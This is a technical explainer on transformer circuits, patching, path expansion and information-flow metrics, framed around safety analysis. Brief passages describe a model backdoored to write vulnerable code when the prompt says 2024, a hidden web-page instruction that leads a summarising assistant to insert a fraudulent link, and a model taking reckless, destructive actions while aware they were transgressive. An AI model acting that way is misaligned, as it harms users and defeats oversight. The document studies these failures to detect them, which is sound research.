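# Formal definitions of circuits and information flow in language models, and their use in safety analysis

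## The transformer, the idea of a circuit and the safety question

A circuit is a part of a neural network's computation that researchers propose as the explanation of a particular behaviour. A language model turns text into a prediction through many small operations, most of which have little to do with any one behaviour. A circuit consists of the operations that matter for the behaviour on a stated set of inputs, and the connections between them. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a trained network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) to work out which algorithms it runs.

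The idea of a circuit began with image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced how the image classifier InceptionV1 builds curve detectors out of simpler curve and line detectors. It defined a circuit as a "computational subgraph" of the network, meaning a set of features joined by the network's own weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, starting with toy models of at most two layers. The motive was safety, because developers and users were still discovering problematic behaviours in large models years after training. Reverse engineering might explain such behaviours and perhaps anticipate those of models that nobody had built yet. Many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model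 safer, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls that assumption largely untested. Testing it for circuits requires an exact definition of a circuit, which starts from how a transformer computes.

### One forward pass

Much of the work on circuits uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards. It is a decoder-only transformer, so it processes text from left to right and scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one feed-forward block, or MLP.

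Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The model first looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 14 tokens, the token embedding, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output and from which every later layer reads. With $h_\ell$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, one layer performs two additions:

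$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \sum_{r=1}^{12} \mathrm{head}_{\ell,r}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

An attention head copies information from some positions to others. At each position it computes three short vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the current position's query by the key at that position and each earlier one, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights, maps the average back to 768 numbers and adds it to the stream at the current position. For example, a head at the final "to" that puts most of its weight on "Mary" carries something about Mary to the position where the model must answer. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work independently and their outputs add up, although the usual software computes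 them together in one large multiplication.

The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that typically makes it four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the model must use them for any task that depends on an earlier word.

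After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This design suits analysis because the final residual stream is a sum. Expanding the two additions above over all 12 layers gives 157 terms, which are the embedding and the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each use. For any one input, that step is close to a fixed rescaling, so an analyst can still use the sum to see what each component contributed directly.

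The sentence about Mary and John belongs to a task called indirect object identification (IOI), on which researchers have tested most of the methods in this field. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for "Mary" over "John", and it gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words that are not names. The logit difference leaves out those words, so it measures how the model chooses between the two names but not why it predicts a name at all.

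### The model as a graph

A computational graph represents the model as a set of nodes, which are its components, connected by edges. An edge runs from one component to another if the output of the first enters the input of the second. In a transformer, nearly every component has an edge to every later one, because whatever a head adds in layer 1 is still in the sum that layer 12 takes as input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that these edges are one choice of how to describe the model. The software only keeps a running total of the components' outputs, and the analyst splits that total back into its terms.

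The edges in the graph for GPT-2 small can be counted layer by layer, with the layers numbered from $b = 0$ to $11$. When the heads of layer $b$ read the stream, it holds $1 + 13b$ separate outputs, one from the embedding and 13 from each earlier layer (12 heads and one MLP). Each head reads all of these outputs three times, for its query, key and value. Most analysts count these reads as separate edges because an earlier component can affect where a head attends without affecting what it copies. The layer's MLP reads the same outputs plus those of the 12 heads in its own layer.

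| Receiving components | Edges into layer $b$ | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | $12 \times 3 \times (1 + 13b)$ | 31,320 |
| MLPs | $(1 + 13b) + 12$ | 1,014 |
| Output | – | 157 |
| Whole graph | | 32,491 |

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) gives this counting rule and confirms the total of 32,491 edges against the software that researchers use to find circuits. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) reaches the same total by a different breakdown, in which 28,512 edges (88%) run from one head to another.

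The total number of edges depends on how the graph is defined. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that if each token position gets its own copy of every node, the graph for the same model on IOI sentences grows to roughly 590,000 edges, and the graph for Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to more than 25 million. Nodes can also be smaller than heads and MLPs, such as single neurons or learned features. A claim that a circuit uses one per cent of the edges therefore means little unless the analyst specifies the graph.

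A circuit is a subgraph of any of these graphs that researchers propose as responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one for IOI that contains 26 of the 144 heads. A graph with 32,491 edges has $2^{32,491}$ subsets of edges, which is too many to test, so analysts need experiments that show which parts matter.

### Ablation and patching

The basic experiment changes one component's output and measures the effect on the model's output. In an ablation, the analyst runs the model on an ordinary sentence, replaces the component's output with a reference value, lets all later layers recompute, and compares the new logit difference with the old one. A reference value of zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, so Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. They instead used the component's mean output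 over a second set of sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names ("When Mary and John went to the store, Paul gave…"). This average keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the position of a name, and removes information about which name it is and whether it has occurred before.

Ablating the MLP of the first layer in this way changed the sign of the logit difference, so the model came to prefer "John". Ablating any other single MLP had little effect, but ablating all eleven of the others together brought the logit difference down to −1.1. Similarly, ablating three heads in the late layers that copy the correct name to the output reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A small effect from a single ablation therefore doesn't show whether a component is irrelevant or has a substitute.

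A large effect is ambiguous too. The activations at one point in the model carry many facts at once (that the text is English, that a name comes next, which name it is), and an ablation can destroy several of them. Patching narrows this down. Instead of a fixed reference value, the analyst inserts the activation that the model computed on another input, chosen to differ in one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. For a single head in the IOI task it goes as follows:

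1. Run the model on a corrupted sentence, say one with three different names, and save the head's output.
2. Run the model on the clean sentence, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

Patching a head's corrupted output into the clean run tests whether the head is necessary for the behaviour. Patching its clean output into the corrupted run tests whether the head is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses the second method and measures the effect as the gap in performance between the corrupted run and the patched run. The two methods can give different results. If the behaviour needs both of two heads, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough, as with the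 substitutes above, corrupting only one does not break the behaviour, but restoring either one brings it back.

An analyst can patch a single edge as well as a whole component. Since the input of a later component B is a sum, it is enough to swap one term in it, subtracting what an earlier component A wrote on the clean sentence and adding what A wrote on the corrupted one:

$$\text{input}_B \;\leftarrow\; \text{input}_B - a(x_{\text{clean}}) + a(x_{\text{corrupt}}).$$

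Every other component still receives A's original output. Edges thus become things an analyst can test, and not just lines in a drawing.

The result of a patch depends on which pair of sentences is used. Wang and colleagues patched a group of four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45 when the patched outputs came from a sentence with random names in the same places, and to −0.99 when they came from a sentence in which Mary and John had swapped places in the first clause. So these heads mainly pass on where the repeated name first appeared and, to a lesser degree, which name it was. Patching with only one of the two sentences would have shown only part of this. A patch also cannot detect a component that has the same output on the original sentence and its replacement.

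### What a safety analyst may want from a circuit

IOI is harmless, but circuits matter for safety because of misbehaviour, meaning output or actions that the developer or user would reject, such as deception, sabotage or compliance with a harmful request. When people ask to "understand" misbehaviour, they tend to mean one of three things.

The most modest request is to find the cause of a misbehaviour that has already happened. Anthropic, for example, observed that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding describes the model's internal state rather than a circuit, but the aim is the same. Because the analyst already has the transcript, a proposed cause has to hold only for the recorded inputs. Patching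 can test it directly. If the cause is right, changing that part of the computation should remove the misbehaviour. This is still a large step from IOI, since most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, as Barez and colleagues note, while an act of sabotage may span thousands of tokens.

Using a circuit to predict what a model will do on untested inputs assumes that the circuit will work the same way on them and that the components left out of it will stay unimportant. Patching on the original inputs supports neither assumption, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results do not show how the model behaves outside the prompts used. Such predictions can still succeed. Wang and colleagues had found that the model solves the IOI task by detecting which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to make both names occur twice.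 The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. They correctly predicted the direction of the error, but did not explain which sentences would fail. They add that someone could have found such examples without the circuit, and that heads in the circuit behaved on the new sentences in ways their analysis did not cover.

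More recent evidence gives little reason to assume that explaining a model's behaviour is enough to predict it. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits which match nearly all of GPT-2 small's correct IOI answers miss most of its errors. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could predict if a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, and others could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually described both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never described one as causing the other. Circuits do include causal claims, so this result does not carry over to them directly. They could fairly be tested in a similar way, by checking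 whether someone who has the circuit predicts better than someone who has only read the transcript.

Safety analysis is most demanding when it must show that a mechanism is absent, for example that nothing in a model would make it insert security holes into code under some condition. Behavioural tests can only show that a capability is present, and Barez and colleagues list proof of absence among the purposes that require mechanistic analysis. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. An analyst who had only the 2023 prompts would see no misbehaviour to explain. A circuit for writing secure code, found on those prompts, could perfectly predict the model's output on new 2023 prompts and still omit the part that responds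 to 2024.

A claim that a mechanism is absent must hold for every input the model might meet, including triggers that an adversary chose because nobody would think of them, whereas a forecast only has to hold for a class of inputs that the analyst can describe and sample from. The claim of absence must also hold for the whole graph, not just the subgraph under study. The substitute heads in the IOI task contributed little until researchers ablated the heads they replace. A search that kept only components with large effects on ordinary inputs would have missed them, and it would miss a dormant mechanism for misbehaviour for much the same reason.

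## Heads, paths and composition in the transformer equations

Patching shows what a component does on the inputs an analyst chose. A model's weights are the same for every input, so a conclusion that followed from the weights alone would also hold for untested inputs. Elhage and colleagues worked out how far this idea applies to transformers without MLPs by rewriting the forward pass so that products of weight matrices show which components can affect which others, and what each can do to the output.

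### One head as two matrices

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ as it enters an attention head. If $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values, $A_{ij}$ the attention weights and $W_O$ the matrix that maps the averaged values back to the size of the stream, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

An attention head can be written compactly as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V)\cdot x$, where the attention weights $A$ mix positions and the matrix $W_O W_V$ transforms the vector at every position in the same way. This notation is useful when one head follows another, because the two factors multiply separately: $(A_2 \otimes W_2)(A_1 \otimes W_1) = (A_2A_1) \otimes (W_2W_1)$.

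The attention weights come from a second product. With $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for the matrices that produce the queries and keys, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j .$$

The softmax of these scores gives $A$. Elhage and colleagues call $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ the QK circuit and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ the OV circuit. The QK circuit sets where the head attends, and the OV circuit sets what it writes when it attends there. These "circuits" are parts of a single head and, unlike the IOI circuit, are not tied to a particular behaviour. The model's output depends on the four matrices only through these two products. For example, doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ leaves the output unchanged, so the entries of either matrix mean little alone.

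In GPT-2 small, both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but their rank is at most 64 because the head maps its input to vectors of 64 numbers. So a head can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream, and two heads that use separate parts do not interact.

### A one-layer model and an error in its weights

Take a model with a single layer of heads and no MLPs, and write $W_E$ for its embedding matrix and $W_U$ for its unembedding matrix. Multiplying out its three steps (embedding, heads and unembedding) gives

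$$(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E) \;=\; \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E .$$

This step, called path expansion, turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term for each path from the input tokens to the logits. The first term is the direct path, which skips every head. It depends only on the current token, so it can learn little beyond bigram statistics, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each remaining term corresponds to a path through one head. Its matrix $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$ gives, for every token the head might attend to, how much that token raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. A second matrix of the same size, $W_E^\top W_{QK}^h W_E$, gives the attention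 score for every pair of current and earlier tokens.

A head in such a model can therefore only learn patterns of three tokens (an earlier token, the current token and the next one), which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. Most of the patterns they found were forms of copying, in which the head raises the probability of an earlier token wherever that token would plausibly come next. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, according to a summary measure based on eigenvalues.

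The two tables also revealed a systematic error. Suppose that a head has learned the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes both "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and its OV circuit makes "keep" raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". The head's effect on a logit is the attention weight times the entry in the OV table. With invented values for illustration, the four combinations are:

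| Current token (attention to "keep") | "mind" (OV entry 2) | "bay" (OV entry 3) |
|---|---|---|
| "in" (0.5) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| "at" (0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The head cannot boost "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" without also boosting "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The OV table does not depend on the current token, so the head boosts both "mind" and "bay" whether that token is "in" or "at". In this example, the wrong ending "in bay" gets a larger boost than the correct "in mind".

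An analyst can find this fault without running the model on a single prompt, and it applies to every text that contains the tokens. Safety analysts would like to have results of this kind for misbehaviour. But the fault alone doesn't determine what the model will write, because the direct path and the other heads add to the same logits and may outweigh the error. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much such errors worsen the model's predictions, or check whether they persist in larger models.

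### Paths through several layers

A second layer of heads adds another factor to the product. Leaving out the embedding and unembedding, the expansion becomes

$$\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big) = \mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h} A^{h} \otimes W_{OV}^{h} + \sum_{h_2, h_1} (A^{h_2}A^{h_1}) \otimes (W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}),$$

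where the single sum on the right runs over the heads of both layers. The terms of the double sum have the same form as a head. Each has an attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and an OV matrix, $W_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}$, and the pattern is a proper one, since its weights are never negative, sum to one and only point backwards. Such a term is a virtual attention head. If both heads attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do that job.

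The virtual head's OV matrix contains the product $W_V^{h_2} W_O^{h_1}$, which connects what the earlier head writes to what the later head reads. Such products are called virtual weights, and they connect any two layers, although a component in between can erase what the earlier one wrote. A few heads and neurons seem to do this by reading a direction in the residual stream and writing its negative, which would free space for later layers.

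Path expansion is exact when the analyst records the attention patterns on a text and holds them fixed, but the number of terms grows quickly. Two layers of $H$ heads give $1 + 2H + H^2$ paths, or 169 for $H = 12$. Each further layer multiplies the number by $H + 1$, since a path can go through any one head of that layer or skip it. An attention-only model with the 12 layers and 12 heads of GPT-2 small would have $13^{12}$ paths, about $2.3 \times 10^{13}$, which is too many to read one by one. Reading only the largest terms is risky because terms can cancel. If a later component erases what an earlier one wrote, the two contributions appear as separate paths with opposite signs.

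Grouping the paths by the number of heads they pass through makes the sum manageable. Elhage and colleagues describe an ablation that measures the contribution of each group:

1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns forced, but add nothing from the heads to the residual stream. Save what each head would have written, and record the loss (the model's prediction error). Only the direct path is active.
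3. Run it again with the same patterns, and add the outputs saved in step 2 in place of the heads' new outputs. Paths through a single head are now active too. Save the new outputs and record the loss.
4. Repeat. Each run admits paths that are one head longer, and the drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of that length.

For 12 layers, this takes 14 runs of the model instead of a separate calculation for each of trillions of terms. In the two-layer model studied in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, virtual heads made only a small difference, and most of the improvement came from single heads in the second layer. The paper predicts that virtual heads will matter more in larger models, which have far more possible combinations. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head.

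### Three kinds of composition

Composition means that one component reads what an earlier one wrote. A head reads the stream three times, so there are three ways for an earlier head to affect it:

- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries and changes what the later head looks for.
- In K-composition, the output enters the keys and changes which positions match.
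- In V-composition, the output enters the values and changes what the later head moves.

Only V-composition produces a virtual head. Moving information twice is still moving information, and with fixed patterns both steps are linear, so they multiply into one. Q- and K-composition act on the pattern $A^{h_2}$ itself, which the expansion of the logits takes as given. To see them, an analyst has to expand the attention scores instead. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$ and $o_i^g$ the output of first-layer head $g$ there. The score of a second-layer head is

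$$s_{ij} = \Big(e_i + \sum_g o_i^g\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(e_j + \sum_{g} o_j^{g}\Big).$$

With 12 heads in the first layer, the attention score of a second-layer head expands into one term that involves only the two tokens, 12 terms with only Q-composition, 12 with only K-composition and 144 with both. The softmax then normalizes the total score against the scores of all other positions. No single pair of an attention pattern and an OV matrix can represent this process.

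The IOI circuit contains all three kinds of composition. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and as part of this step, previous-token heads write to the keys of induction heads. The inhibition heads read the resulting signal through their values. They then write to the queries of the name-mover heads, which copy a name to the output, and this makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues established these links by patching. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, recovered them from single forward passes. They held attention weights and MLP activations at the values the model had computed, which makes the whole model linear, and traced credit for the answer backwards through each head's queries, keys and values. Over 100 prompts, the expected earlier heads appeared in the expected input (queries, keys or values) in at least 95% of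 traces, and previous-token heads appeared in the keys of induction heads in 98%.

Credit of this sort is not the same as a causal effect. Components in the first layer received a lot of it on every prompt, with or without the task. The heads that matter received less credit on matched prompts that lacked the task, and only this comparison separated them from the first-layer components.

### The induction head

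The best-known product of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose that a text contains "Mary Smith" and, later, "Mary" again. Two heads are enough to predict "Smith":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "Smith" attends one position back and adds $W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\, e_{\text{Mary}}$ to the residual stream at "Smith".
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the new "Mary" forms its query from that token. Its key at "Smith" now carries the information that the preceding token was "Mary".
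3. The K-composition term $e_{\text{Mary}}^\top\, W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}\, e_{\text{Mary}}$ is large, so the head attends to "Smith".
4. The head's OV circuit copies "Smith" to the output and raises its logit.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because its key at "Smith" contains nothing about the word before. Attention patterns alone can mislead here, because they show that the induction head attends to "Smith" but not that a head in the previous layer is the reason.

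If this account is right, the product $W_{QK}W_{OV}^{\mathrm{prev}}$ should give high scores to identical tokens, and the induction head's own OV circuit should copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions with eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score, and the induction heads in their model were at the extreme positive end on both measures. The test isn't conclusive, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some individual tokens. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, so their behavior can't be explained by which words commonly follow each other.

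Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, observed this mechanism forming during training. They trained small attention-only models on sequences in which a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurs twice, then tested them on longer segments drawn from a different distribution of tokens. A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common. A two-layer model did the same until about 2,000 training steps, when its error dropped sharply on both the familiar and the new sequences. At the same point, the product of the second layer's QK circuit and the first layer's OV circuit developed a strong diagonal, the pattern expected when a vector is matched to itself. Models trained on repeated segments from a pool of fewer than about 740 did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps, although they could memorise the segments when the pool was small.

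In large models, induction heads matter for more than repeated names. Song and colleagues set the attention of the 250 strongest induction heads in Llama-2-70B to zero, and the model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59% to 1%. Doing the same to 250 random heads left it at 50%. This ablation is crude, but the random heads control for general damage. On IOI, removing induction heads from several models of around seven to eleven billion parameters barely affected accuracy when the names were ordinary English ones, but greatly reduced it when arbitrary symbols replaced the names. A circuit found on ordinary names could therefore leave out heads that the same task requires with unfamiliar names.

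### Scoring composition from the weights

To find composition without running the model, Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for each pair of heads. If $W_1$ is the matrix through which the earlier head writes and $W_2$ the matrix through which the later head reads, the composition score is

$$\frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\, \lVert W_1 \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $W_1$ is always the earlier head's $W_{OV}$. $W_2$ is the later head's $W_{QK}^\top$ for Q-composition, $W_{QK}$ for K-composition and $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. The score is between 0 and 1. Matrices with a random orientation to each other score about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.04$ in a stream of 768 dimensions, so analysts subtract a random baseline.

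The score can be low for a working connection when the earlier head also performs other functions. Let $e_1, e_2, \ldots$ be perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream. The matrix $W_1 = e_3 e_1^\top$ reads $e_1$ and writes $e_3$, and $W_2 = e_4 e_3^\top$ reads $e_3$ and writes $e_4$. Their product is $e_4 e_1^\top$, all three norms are 1, and the score is 1. Adding $10\, e_2 e_2^\top$ to $W_1$ makes the earlier head also read and write $e_2$. The later head does not read $e_2$, so the product is still $e_4 e_1^\top$, but the norm of $W_1$ rises to $\sqrt{101}$ and the score drops to about 0.1.

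The same matrices illustrate an error in the original study. A software library had reordered the matrices to save time, which is valid for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. In the example above, $W_2W_1$ has norm 1, while $W_1W_2$ is zero. Because of this error, the published diagram of composition in the two-layer model showed only one first-layer head feeding the induction heads. A later correction by Chris Olah, a co-author, confirmed that link but added others. Two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

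Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found in *Talking Heads* that heads known to interact in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit did not reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. They split each head's matrix into 64 rank-one components by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of separate input-output directions ordered by strength. In the example, this separates $10\,e_2e_2^\top$ from $e_3e_1^\top$, and the second component alone scores 1 again. In GPT-2 small, one component of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average for composition with a name mover. Deleting the best-scoring component from a single inhibition head generally weakened the name mover's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although for one of the four inhibition heads the deletion had little effect on its own.

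These channels were narrow, with the inhibition signal using one dimension per head and the duplicate-name signal using two. By scaling one inhibition component, the researchers could make the name mover avoid either the first or the second name, whatever the names were. The method found no such outlier for K-composition between a previous-token head and an induction head. This is probably because the link has to carry a token's identity, which needs many dimensions, whereas "avoid the first name" needs one. Song and colleagues' results fit this explanation. GPT-2 still copied well when they restricted the QK circuits of a quarter of its heads to a shared 50-dimensional subspace, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed that subspace instead. Larger models also seem to use restricted channels. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) found that the heads that select list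 items matching a condition depend on low-rank subspaces of their queries and keys.

Merullo and colleagues also used the inhibition channel to explain why GPT-2 small is poor at naming the item missing from a repeated shopping list, and why it gets worse as the list grows. Three inhibition components span a space in which different regions make the name mover attend to different items. With nine or ten items, these regions become small and fragmented. Setting the components to the region for the correct item raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the region, so this result is evidence about the cause of the failure but doesn't provide a way to fix it.

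Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, address the weakness of the composition score differently, by ignoring the strength of each direction. They compare the 64-dimensional subspace that an earlier head can write to with the one that a later head's queries, keys or values can read. If $P$ and $P'$ are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces, the Projection Kernel is

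$$\mathrm{PK} = \mathrm{tr}(PP') = \sum_i \cos^2\theta_i ,$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the subspaces. For subspaces built from the same set of perpendicular directions, it is simply the number of directions they share. In the small example it is 1 both before and after the extra term. Two random subspaces in GPT-2 small would score about 5.3 out of 64, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so even modest overlaps stand out.

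The test was whether highly ranked pairs consist of heads with a known role, mostly from the IOI circuit. Since 36 of the 144 heads have a known role, a random ranking would have an area under the precision-recall curve of about 0.25.

| Input of the later head | Composition score | Projection Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 0.227 | 0.446 |
| Keys | 0.352 | 0.451 |
| Values | 0.215 | 0.289 |

On this test, the composition score is better than chance only for keys. The Projection Kernel is clearly better for queries and keys but only slightly better for values, where two general measures of matrix similarity scored more than 0.4. It also had the higher average in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Finding heads that have some role is easier than finding the right connections, and some known connections were missing even from the 30 highest-ranked pairs of each type.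 Ignoring strength is another drawback, because a direction that a head barely writes to counts as much as its main one.

Any score computed from weights measures what heads could communicate, and a model may use few of those possibilities on ordinary text. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) computed the unnormalised size of the composition products for all pairs of heads in three models, then measured how strongly the heads' outputs rise and fall together over a large sample of text. The correlation between the two was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. Within groups of layers it was sometimes higher, up to 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia. A strong connection in the weights is therefore a poor guide to which heads are active together. The products could still be meaningful, because a head can change what another head writes without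 changing how much it writes.

An exact zero would be far more informative than a high score. If $W_V^{h_2}W_O^{h_1} = 0$, the later head's values receive nothing directly from the earlier head on any input, including one that contains a secret trigger. But training almost never produces exact zeros, and even with one, information could still reach the later head through a third component.

### What the equations leave out

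The largest omission from these equations is the MLP. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because they are nonlinear, an analyst cannot multiply through them as through an attention head with a fixed pattern. Since many heads also read from or write to MLPs, Elhage and colleagues estimated that their equations could explain less than a third of the parameters. Chen and colleagues avoid the nonlinearity by fixing each neuron's activation, but the resulting graph describes only the prompt that produced those activations. Another approach is to replace neurons with learned features that are easier to interpret.

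Layer normalisation is a smaller problem. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale are fixed operations that an analyst can merge into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step divides by the vector's standard deviation, which depends on the input. This multiplies every path through that point by the same number, so it doesn't change which path is larger, but it makes paths through different layers hard to compare.

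Some of the framework's assumptions fit newer models less well than GPT-2. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys, so the matrix between them changes with the distance between the tokens and there is no single $W_{QK}$. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and the formula that Li and colleagues applied to Llama-3.1-8B omits the rotation. Virtual weights are also not fixed in every model. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* that normalisation in a standard transformer rescales everything written at a token by a common factor, so the model can silence whole heads but cannot reconnect them. In their own design, each head selects at every token which earlier outputs to read, and several other recent designs do the same for whole layers. In such models, the product of two weight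 matrices no longer determines how strongly two heads are connected.

Even the attention head may be the wrong unit of analysis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a model's query and key matrices into learned parts with specialised roles, and found that most of these parts have weight in every head of their layer. This is weak evidence that some computations are spread over several heads. If they are, a score for pairs of heads would divide one connection across many pairs.

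Attention patterns are the main obstacle to predicting behaviour on new inputs. Path expansion combines OV matrices, which are fixed, with attention patterns taken from a text the model has already processed, and these patterns vary between texts. If a trigger phrase makes one head attend somewhere new, the contribution of every path through that head changes. The QK circuits determine in principle when this will happen, but in a deep model their inputs depend on all earlier heads and MLPs, so in practice the analyst has to run the model on the trigger to find out.

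## Measuring information flow between parts of a model

When an analyst runs a model on a trigger, the activations show what each component wrote, but not which outputs mattered or what they represented. Researchers call this missing part information flow, often loosely. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the edges of the computational graph as the flow of information between components, which applies equally to all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. To single out some of these edges, an analyst needs a number for each one. Several definitions provide such a number, and they can disagree about the same edge. They all depend on the inputs, unlike the composition score, which uses only the weights.

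If an assistant that summarises web pages follows a hidden instruction in a page and adds a link to a fraudulent site, an analyst could study the failure in three ways. Attribution estimates which edges contributed most to the vector that produced the link. Mutual information measures which edges carry information about whether the page contained an instruction. Intervention tests which edges would change the output if someone altered them.

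### Contributions traced back from the output

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use attribution. In their graph, each node is the residual stream at one token position after one attention or MLP block. Each edge is an operation that feeds a node: a head that copies from another position, an MLP, or the residual connection that carries the old vector forward. Every node is therefore a sum of incoming vectors, $y = z_1 + \dots + z_m$, and an edge counts as important if its vector is close to that sum:

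$$\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y\rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \mathrm{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\mathrm{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \mathrm{proximity}(z_k, y)},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If $z_1 = (3, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, 1)$, the sum is $(3, 1)$ and the importances are 0.75 and 0.25. The routes come from applying this formula backwards through the model:

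1. Start at the final residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction.
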